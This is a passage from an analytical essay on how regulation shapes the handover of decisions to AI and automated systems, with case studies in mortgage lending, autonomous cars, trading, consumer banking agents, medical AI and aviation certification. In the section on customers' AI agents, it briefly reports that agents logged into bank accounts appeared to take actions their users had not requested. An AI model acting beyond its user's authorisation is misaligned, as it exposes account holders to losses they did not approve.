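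The rules also differed from a reliability threshold. Capital requirements and lawsuits make a loan more expensive for a bank whether an officer or an AI system approves it. A threshold restricts only the use of AI, so a bank that can't use an AI system can still offer the loan through an officer. That alone should mean fewer borrowers leave. Displacement should also be easier in mortgages than in many other kinds of lending, because a shadow bank can sell a standard mortgage within weeks, while a lender that finances vans may have to fund its loans itself.

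The change of supervisor most resembles a threshold, because the lenders kept their business and got a stricter examiner. Online lenders charged 14 to 16 basis points more than others, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. Buchak and colleagues interpret the difference as what borrowers pay for a better product. If borrowers will pay that much for convenience, some would probably leave a bank that validation made slower.

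Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019) found in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* that online lenders processed applications about 20% faster than other lenders, and that their loans did not default more often. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than others with equivalent risk. For loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, the gap was about the same at online lenders as elsewhere. Moving these decisions to more automated firms therefore made them faster, but not clearly more or less reliable.

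The new lenders did not keep most of the default risk. According to Chicago Booth, online lenders relied almost entirely on market support from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so much of the risk ended up with institutions that the government had already rescued once. Shadow banks also have no deposits to use when other funding runs out, and slides by Buchak and colleagues show that the largest of them left the market immediately after the crisis. It is harder to say whether total risk grew, because banks held fewer bad mortgages but the country depended more on lenders that could leave the market in a bad year.

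Seru (2019), a co-author of the paper, argued in a lecture that regulators have to analyse a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together. In a follow-up paper, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues accounted for the links between the two groups and found that central bank purchases in the mortgage market affect lending far more than changes in capital requirements do. This result is a reason for caution about rules as an explanation.

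Regulators did respond to the shift of mortgage business to non-banks, but slowly. State supervisors agreed on model standards for non-bank mortgage servicers in 2021. In 2024 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators, reported that non-banks had made about two thirds of new mortgages in 2022, and asked Congress and the states for stronger powers. The report came about a decade after most of the shift that Buchak and colleagues measured.

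### Uber's move to Arizona

A car company can respond to a state's testing rules by quickly moving its cars elsewhere. On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with an employee at the wheel. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, which twenty companies had, but Uber argued that its cars did not need one because a person had to monitor them at all times. A week later, the state revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. The next day, Uber loaded them onto a truck bound for Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly invited the company.

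On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it changed the classification it discarded its record of her path. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

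The employee at the wheel was supposed to catch such errors, but she was watching a television programme on her phone. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her position was like that of a loan officer who approves a system's decisions all day, but she had less time to react.

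Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona. Uber had already stopped driving in all its test cities. It closed the Arizona operation in May and resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh in December, with two people in each car. It later sold the whole unit to Aurora, a competitor, under a 2020 agreement.

This is a clear example of displacement, because the same cars moved to a state with lighter rules within a day of the stricter state's decision. But California's rule was hardly a reliability threshold. The permit cost $150 and set no maximum error rate, though it did require companies to report crashes and each time a person had to take over from the software. Such reports might have drawn attention to Uber's performance in Arizona. According to the *New York Times*, its cars there were struggling in early 2018 to go 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo was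 reporting an average of about 5,600 miles in California. The two companies may have counted interventions differently, but a gap this wide would have been hard to overlook.

The case doesn't establish that the move caused the death, because Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017 and could have legally tested the same software there with the same inattentive operator. Most of the twenty companies that had accepted California's terms stayed, so generalizing from Uber alone would overestimate how many firms leave.

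Another robotaxi company, Cruise, shows how a strict state can affect the rest of the country. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the company had withheld information about the crash. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, though it still had permission to operate in Arizona and Texas, because it valued its reputation and its relationship with regulators more than the remaining rides. Strict regulation is therefore less likely to push deployment elsewhere when the regulator's judgement also informs people outside its jurisdiction.

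States still have different rules for driverless cars. California requires separate permits to test with a driver, test without one and offer the cars to the public, and a different agency must approve carrying paying passengers. The state can also narrow a permit after granting it, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. Arizona mainly requires companies to certify that their cars can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if something fails. In 2017 Texas barred its cities from regulating the cars, and in 2025 it passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation to operate without a driver. That authorisation rests largely on the company's own statements, though the state can suspend it.

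Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020 and won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in 2023. The three-year gap is consistent with California's process delaying the handover, but some of it would have existed under identical rules because wide, dry suburban streets are easier to drive on than San Francisco's. After a death, Arizona's regulators removed one company but left the general rules nearly as light as before.

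### Automated trading and Knight Capital

Share trading became heavily automated within a regulated industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, estimated in 2010 that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, typically accounted for at least half of the volume in US shares. No regulator had asked anyone to show that a trading program made errors less often than a human trader. Firms automated execution (how and when to place an order) as soon as it was profitable, though at several large firms people still decide what to trade.

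The firms writing these programs were not always regulated. Some brokers allowed naked access, which let clients send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name with no check in between. An unregistered trading firm could therefore use the broker's licence. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule to end this practice in November 2010, six months after US share prices briefly collapsed in the flash crash. The rule requires brokers to have automatic checks that block an order if it would exceed a preset limit on credit or capital, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker itself must control these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

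Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers in US shares, showed why such limits matter and how a firm can have a limit without enforcing it. In summer 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's later order, a technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a software switch that had activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using the function in 2003, and in 2005 it had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete.

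When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept placing new buy and sell orders. From 212 customer orders, the server generated over four million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Staff suspected the new code and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there as well. By the time Knight stopped the system, the firm held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It lost over $460 million, needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

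If Knight had first tested the new code on 2,995 orders without an error, the result would have supported an error-rate limit of 1 in 1,000. That result would have been correct, because the new code worked. The failure occurred because one machine did not have the new code, so testing the code on more orders would not have revealed the problem.

A cap on positions can limit losses even from a fault nobody foresaw. Knight lost about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unintended positions it had accumulated. If its computers had been unable to build up more than $100 million in such positions, a 7% loss would have been $7 million. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions appeared, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order, and the monitoring system relied on people to notice the problem.

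The cap also has to apply to the total across transactions. Knight's server bought and sold about 397 million shares in four million trades, or roughly 100 shares at a time. A limit on the size of each order would have let nearly all of these trades through. For the same reason, a bank has to cap the total its loan agent pays out each day as well as each payment.

Proof therefore addresses how often a system fails, while a cap limits the loss from each failure. A firm with only caps could still lose the maximum every week, and one that relies on proof alone is exposed to failures nobody thought of. Caps were enough to make trading tolerable because most trading mistakes lose money, and the firm that makes them usually bears the loss.

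The handover moved risk from many traders, who made small and varied mistakes, to programs that could repeat one mistake thousands of times a minute. It is unclear whether total risk increased, since automation also made trading much cheaper for ordinary investors, but sudden large failures became possible. Regulators responded within a few years. The Market Access Rule took effect in 2011, a year before Knight's failure, and Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under it, with a penalty of $12 million. Exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares automatically, and since 2018 EU rules have required firms to test their trading algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders at once. These rules deal with a single firm's program. They would not as easily contain a fault that 凤凰网 describes, in which an update from a shared supplier causes trading systems at several institutions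 to miscalculate at the same time.

### Customers who hand their accounts to AI

In autumn 2026, American banks found that customers were giving their passwords to general AI assistants, which then logged in as the customer. This was much like naked access in trading. Meta had launched one such assistant, Muse, in September. Mills (2026) found in the Axios report *Scoop* that large banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. Some agents contacted call centres or seemed to do things their users had not asked for. The banks often could not tell whether they were dealing with an agent or, if they were, whether it was following instructions. Morgan Stanley denied having seen rogue agents on its platforms.

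In most cases the customer had probably agreed to the access. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quotes the Axios reporter explaining that many customers were handing over a password, against the bank's terms, to an agent that the bank had not vetted. No validator had tested the agent either. A bank that would spend months checking its own payment agent could therefore have untested outside agents operating in its customers' accounts.

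The banks reacted within weeks. In one week of October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. Most banks still allow, or plan to allow, read-only access, so an agent can see a balance and recommend a transfer, but the customer has to make it. For customers who follow the rules, this limits agents to the lowest level of autonomy.

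Besides safety, the banks have a financial motive for restricting agents, and an agent that made no mistakes would cost them the most. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes a calculation by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could move the money to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined profit.

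The restrictions are therefore a poor example of a reliability threshold, even though they delay the handover. A threshold sets out what an agent must do to get access, and these bans contain no such test. That could change. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account for now, but it is working with developers on rules about who pays when an agent makes a mistake. JPMorgan is building its own tools and will keep outside agents away until those tools are ready. Customers may then get as much automation as before, but from the bank's agent, and the bank has less reason to have it move their savings to a competitor.

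Other banks have focused on who is liable for what a customer's AI agent does. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced new terms from 24 November, including a clause on third-party AI tools. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), a transaction made by an agent with the customer's login counts as approved by the customer, even if the agent misunderstood the customer or exceeded its authority. The bank accepts no duty to check whether the agent's instructions are valid. Exceptions apply where consumer protection law requires them. The Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) adds that Citi's new terms hold the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent.

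Whether courts will accept this is uncertain. US law limits what a consumer loses through an unauthorised electronic transfer, but a transfer by someone she gave her password to generally counts as authorised until she tells the bank that person may no longer make transfers. Judges may have to decide whether software can be such a person. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation. The Korea Daily reports that PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to pay for such accidents.

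### What customers know about the risk

The new terms give the decision to the person least able to judge it. Suppose a woman keeps $20,000 in a checking account at 0.1%, and an agent offers to move it to one that pays 4%. She gains about $780 a year. If the agent's only serious failure is to send the whole sum to a fraudster, she should accept as long as the yearly chance of that is below

$780 / $20,000 = 3.9%

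She cannot tell whether the chance is 0.01% or 5%, and she has no validator to ask. If she also believes somebody would refund her, her expected loss seems zero and any agent looks worth using.

Many people hold something like that belief. *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 British bank customers commissioned by the FCA in April 2026, found that only 40% knew they would have no formal route to compensation after following a general chatbot's investment advice. Among all customers, 21% thought they could complain to the firm or take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The share was 41% among those who already used AI for personal finance.

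Delegation was still rare. About 16% of customers used AI for at least one financial task, mostly to summarise information or suggest what to do. Of those users, 14% gave an AI tool continuing access to their data, accounts or software, or about 2% of all customers. Access to data does not necessarily include the power to move money. Separately, 13% of customers said they would let an AI see their banking data in real time. Most people who used AI when choosing a product compared its answer with other sources, and between 14% and 25% followed its suggestion, depending on the product.

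The FCA survey compared regular AI users who trust AI to admit ignorance, or to avoid misleading them, with those who do not. In the trusting group, 51% said they were likely to use an AI that manages money autonomously, compared with 21% of the sceptical group. The trusting users were also about twice as likely to think they could complain if something went wrong (39% compared with 18%). So the first customers to hand over their accounts will probably include many who check least. This weakens the argument that customers will themselves set a sensible threshold, although stated intentions are only a rough guide to what people do.

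The survey was part of the Mills Review, an FCA inquiry into the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills. The review followed criticism of the regulators by members of Parliament, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026). CIO Dive reports that Mills expects "risks [to] shift from harm within a single firm towards system-wide harms" as customers and firms delegate more. The review highlights the terms on which an outside agent may read data, start an action or trigger a process inside a firm. A validation department that examines only the bank's own models does not control those terms.

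With customers' own agents, both decisions and liability moved from banks, which must check their systems, to customers, who cannot check their agents. This happened because people wanted a convenient assistant and an ordinary web login gave it access, not because of the banks' validation rules. Nobody has published figures, so it's too early to say whether losses have grown. But an agent with a password can do anything its user can, so a customer could lose everything in the account.

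This time, regulators are following within months. The FCA's November guidance covers developers of agents as well as banks. Albu reports that US officials privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise an agent and who is liable. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining how banks assign liability for agents' actions. State attorneys general have also asked Congress to act. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) contrasts their request with the federal agencies' choice to leave agents out of their guidance.

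The Market Access Rule suggests one way to handle outside agents. A bank could give each agent its own login, separate from the customer's password, and enforce limits set by the customer, such as payments of up to $200 a day and only to known payees. The bank would need to recognise the agent, which it often can't do while the agent logs in as the customer, but it would not need to prove that Muse is reliable. A total ban may make agents harder to recognise, since it gives customers who want one a reason to keep letting it use their passwords.

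### Unapproved AI inside regulated firms

Employees inside a regulated firm can use AI in decisions without the rules being applied. A loan officer whose bank has not approved an AI system can copy an applicant's payslips into a chatbot on her phone and ask whether to lend. Officially, she decides alone. The chatbot is not in the bank's model inventory, and nobody has validated it.

People have reason to hide this, so good evidence is scarce. The largest survey is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as putting company information into public tools. Two thirds had relied on its output without checking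 its accuracy. The survey covers all kinds of employers, and the figure for banks could be lower because banks monitor their computers closely.

For *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, Blease, Locher and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 British family doctors, who belong to a regulated profession, and found that 20% used generative AI in their clinical work. More than a quarter of these users had asked it to suggest possible diagnoses. The doctors had little official guidance at the time, so many were not breaking any rule. But their patients' diagnoses had begun to depend partly on tools that no regulator had approved for the purpose.

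Banks must keep records of business communications, but for years their staff, including senior managers, discussed business on WhatsApp and personal phones. US regulators have fined firms more than $2 billion for this since 2021. If bankers ignored a simple, well-known rule on that scale because another app was more convenient, some will surely do the same with AI.

A ban alone is therefore likely to lead some staff to use AI without their employer's knowledge. JPMorgan restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT early in 2023, and by 2024 it had given tens of thousands of them its own AI assistant. An approved tool lets the bank see what staff ask and keep the records, although it also makes it easier to rely on AI. Hidden use also makes delay harder to measure. In the British survey, firms reported the systems they knew about, so a strict firm could appear to have kept a decision with its loan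 officers when some of them had been asking a chatbot for a year.

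## Numerical thresholds in medicine and aviation

Medicine and aviation have some public numerical limits on errors. Banks, by contrast, set their own limits for models and seldom publish them, so outsiders can't tell when a system has passed or what the bank did next. One medical AI system met its limit in a trial that ended in 2017, long enough ago to see how quickly a decision is handed over to AI after a system meets its limit.

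### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and treatment works best early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations that doctors recommend. IDx-DR is an AI system that reads photographs of a patient's eyes, taken by a family doctor's staff, and decides on the spot whether the patient needs a specialist. No doctor checks its reading. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, authorised it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

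The evidence came from a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The developers had locked the software before the trial began. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and their grades were taken as correct. The thresholds, which the FDA had discussed in advance, required the system to detect more than 85% of people with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and to clear more than 82.5% of the others (specificity).

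Among the 819 people with complete results, 198 had the disease and IDx-DR found 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%.

IDx-DR exceeded the 85% sensitivity threshold only narrowly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, and a system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find at least 173 of 198 cases about one time in five. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need about 700 people with the disease, or roughly 3,000 participants in total, to have an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that it exceeds 85%. The reading centre had no completed grade for 40 people. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

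The limit makes sense when compared with ordinary care, even though a test that meets it can miss one case in eight. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Suppose 200 of a clinic's 1,000 diabetic patients have the disease. If half of the patients see an ophthalmologist who detects 73% of cases, the clinic finds 73 of the 200. If its staff photograph everyone and use IDx-DR, it finds 174. The system also detected the disease in all 16 people in the trial who had the most advanced form, and patients whose milder disease it misses can repeat the test a year later.

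An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a set of laboratory images. The detection rate was lower in the clinics partly because ordinary staff took the photographs and partly because the experts had better images to compare them with. A threshold for laboratory performance would have been much easier to meet but much less informative about performance in clinics.

### Uptake after the trial

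Use of AI screening remained low after 2018, which suggests that proof of reliability was not the last obstacle. Fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023, according to an analysis cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a database of 11 billion American medical claims, only two uses of AI had passed 10,000 claims by June 2023, and diabetic eye disease was one of them. More than 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, so the true share screened may have been well below 5%. The system's maker has since reported that over 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*,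 but that figure does not show how many patients they test.

Payment was part of the problem, because doctors had no billing code for an autonomous reading until 2021, three years after the authorisation. A similar service without AI suggests that money would have been a problem even if no AI had needed to pass a trial. At four University of California campuses, people read the retinal photographs remotely. All four were unsure in 2022 whether their programmes could last financially, according to *Implementation Mapping of the Collaborative University of California Teleophthalmology Initiative*, and they screened only about half of their diabetic patients.

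The test also takes time. In the trial, staff got all four photographs right at the first attempt for only 65% of participants, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. A busy clinic might reasonably leave the test to someone else, however accurate it is.

The threshold therefore explains at most the wait until 2018, not the slow uptake afterwards. Passing it may even have sped up later steps. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the American Diabetes Association cited the evidence on IDx-DR in 2020, when it first supported autonomous AI in its standards of care. The organisation that rates American health plans then let an AI examination count towards their scores. The maker also accepts liability by contract, which would be very risky if it did not know its error rate. Other companies have followed the same route. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues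 (2026), most of whom work for the maker of a rival system, report three trials of that system with over 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

### Utah's staged prescriptions

Utah is testing a system that reduces physician review as the number of patients passes set thresholds. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

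By the rule for failure-free trials, 100 prescriptions without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%, and 500 show that it is below 0.6%. A system that prescribes wrongly for one patient in 50 would have a 13% chance of getting through the first 100 without an error. The stages provide almost no evidence about rare harm, because a system that seriously injured one patient in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of getting through 500 prescriptions without causing a serious injury.

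These figures assume that the physician notices every mistake. A physician who noticed 30% of them, like the loan officer in the earlier example, could rule out only error rates above 2% after finding no errors in 500 prescriptions.

The weekly sample is an even weaker check. Suppose the system writes 400 prescriptions a week with an error rate of 1%, and the physician looks at 20 of them. The sample would contain an error in only 18% of weeks. The physician would take five or six weeks on average to find the first error, and by then the system would have made about 22.

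This may be enough for acne creams, because the wrong one usually causes no more than irritated skin. Some are unsuitable during pregnancy, so the system still has to ask the right questions. The short list of drugs limits the harm a mistake can cause. Utah would lose that protection if it later added stronger drugs based on the same 500 patients.

Utah's earlier scheme lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. A renewal is a smaller decision than a first prescription because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. But these drugs can do more harm than an acne cream, for example if a patient's kidneys have worsened since the last prescription. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and 250 without an error would support an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate for that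 class. Counting by class makes sense because a good record with blood pressure pills is poor evidence about antidepressants. Doctronic had also told the state that its system agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but deciding on a renewal is a different task.

State and federal law technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The doctors on the state's medical board, who would normally judge a prescriber's competence, had no veto. The board wanted the Doctronic pilot halted, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. By October the state had instead added three more pilots, for acne, refills and pelvic floor therapy,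 according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

### Health advice that needs no approval

Nolla and Doctronic needed Utah's permission because a pharmacist will not dispense most drugs without a valid prescription. A chatbot that only gives advice needs no such permission. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, also reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness.

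The disclaimer matters because American law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, which depends on what the maker offers it for. Software sold to diagnose pneumonia from a patient's description is a device, but a general assistant usually isn't, even if a patient types in the same symptoms and gets the same answer.

Congress created a separate exemption for doctors' software in 2016. It applies if the software does not analyse medical images or signals, and if the doctor can review the basis for each recommendation without relying mainly on the software. On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued two new guidance documents, one on this exemption and one on wellness products, without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They also point out that neither document mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner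 presented both as a way to promote AI innovation.

| Software | FDA's position since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reads retinal photographs and gives a diagnosis | A device that needs authorisation |
| Recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a doctor, who can check the reasons | The FDA eases enforcement for certain products |
| Recommends a treatment to a doctor without showing how it works | More likely to count as a device |
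| Measures blood pressure or glucose for general wellness | Not a focus of oversight, within limits |
| Answers a patient's health questions as a general assistant | In practice no authorisation, if the maker does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment |

The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) explains the main change, which is in the second row. The warning about "black box" software comes from *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker. *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, argues that policy changed much less than other commentators suggested. That seems right for general chatbots, which were already outside the rules in practice. But for doctors' software, the FDA now relies more on the doctor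 to catch a wrong recommendation, although the dermatology experiment showed how easily a plausible source can persuade doctors to give up a correct answer.

Most of the 230 million users probably turned to a chatbot because they already had one on their phones, not because the FDA had blocked a better AI doctor. Many would otherwise have used a search engine or asked nobody, and some will be better off for asking. But the intended-use test gives companies a poor incentive. A company that runs a trial and advertises the result as a diagnosis must follow the device rules, while one that adds a disclaimer can reach far more people without a trial.

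The rules therefore control access to drugs better than they control advice. They don't cover the consequential decision of whether to see a doctor at all. If a man with chest pain stays at home because of a chatbot's diagnosis of indigestion, he needs no prescription, and no reviewer will find his case in a weekly sample.

### How one in a billion becomes a design

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from. Regulators wanted all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the total among them:

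10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The limit applies to a predicted failure rate. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines this rate as the number of failures that engineers expect over the whole life of every aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Engineers cannot test for a rate this low, so they start from the limit and work out a design that meets it.

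Suppose an aircraft cannot fly safely without a flight-control computer, and each computer fails once in 100,000 hours. A single computer would fail 10,000 times as often as the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows. With two independent computers, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. But if 1% of failures affect both computers at once, because they share a power supply or a programming error, the rate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷, or 100 times the limit. Designers therefore spend much of their effort on keeping backups independent.

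Aircraft designers must also assume that any single part can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, according to the training company Sassofia's (2024) account of the European rules. A supplier cannot avoid the need for a backup by calculating that its part is almost perfect. Under the same principle, 20 banks that share a model would have to plan for its failure, however reliable it was.

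Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. A programming error is present from the first flight but causes a failure only under certain conditions, and engineers cannot reliably estimate the probability of that failure. Instead, the more serious a failure would be, the more carefully they must develop the software. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how one standard, ARP 4754, assigns each function an acceptable failure rate, from which the software standard DO-178 derives its levels.

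| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

At level A, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and all code back to a requirement. They also show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. These steps do not demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. In practice, a procedure has replaced the number, much as in a bank's validation, and people trust the procedure because software developed this way has a very good record.

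The procedure can also fail, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft had a function that pushed the nose down based on a single sensor, because Boeing had underestimated what would happen if the function failed. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators worldwide then grounded the aircraft. Congress changed the law in 2020, and the FAA's circular now emphasises that manufacturers must document how such systems can fail and how quickly pilots have to respond.

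### Why machine learning fits badly

A neural network has no line of code that an inspector can trace to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that the network's behaviour comes from its training data and millions of numerical weights, none of which the requirements specify. The paper adds that some systems can give different outputs for identical inputs, so repeating a test does not establish how they behave. That objection applies to language models whose output is partly random, but a small network with fixed weights can give the same output every time.

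Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, review the state of certification in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Researchers have shown that machine learning can satisfy the usual procedures up to level C for a few uses, such as reading runway signs. The standard methods are not enough at levels A and B, because a finite set of tests cannot cover every situation and mathematical proofs about a network quickly become unmanageable as the network grows.

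Christensen and colleagues' own solution works for a new system that warns pilots of collisions. The system's designers calculated the best advice for every situation and stored it in a table. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs over 2 gigabytes, but a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong. Christensen and colleagues therefore compare the network's output with every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a small second table. In flight, the computer checks the second table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

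In simplified versions of the warning system, the network reproduced at least 97% of the original table's entries and the second table supplied the rest, so together they gave the right answer at every point in the original. That guarantee does not cover mistakes in the original table or, without further work, situations that fall between its points. It also depends on having a complete list of right answers, which nobody has for loan applications. Strict certification has a drawback here too, because pilots have to use an older system that often gives false alarms until the new one is ready.

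### Europe's rules for AI in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into levels according to the human's role. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI can decide or act under human oversight, and level 3 AI can operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that AI cannot lower safety expectations and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

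EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The consultation closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had still not responded to the comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA has released only draft guidance for level 3. That guidance, from June 2026, considers operations where the responsible person is far away or absent.

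The industry's technical standard is also late. A joint committee of American and European experts began work on it in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee, set a publication target of June 2026, but the target has since moved to December. American bank regulators left agents out of their guidance because the technology was new, whereas in aviation a new technology generally stays out of critical systems until its developers find an accepted way to show that it is safe.

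### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. They argue that existing cockpit automation makes this possible. EASA commissioned Dutch and German research institutes to find out whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

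The clearest problem with solo flying is that the pilot may fall ill. In a simulation, a colleague in the next seat took an average of 90 seconds to notice. Cameras and heart monitors are less accurate, especially if the pilot is confused but still conscious. Software could check for illogical commands, but the pilot may not give any commands during a quiet cruise. A solo pilot also has nobody to cross-check her decisions, and a colleague who has just woken up may be groggy for as long as 35 minutes. Toilet breaks have to be considered too.

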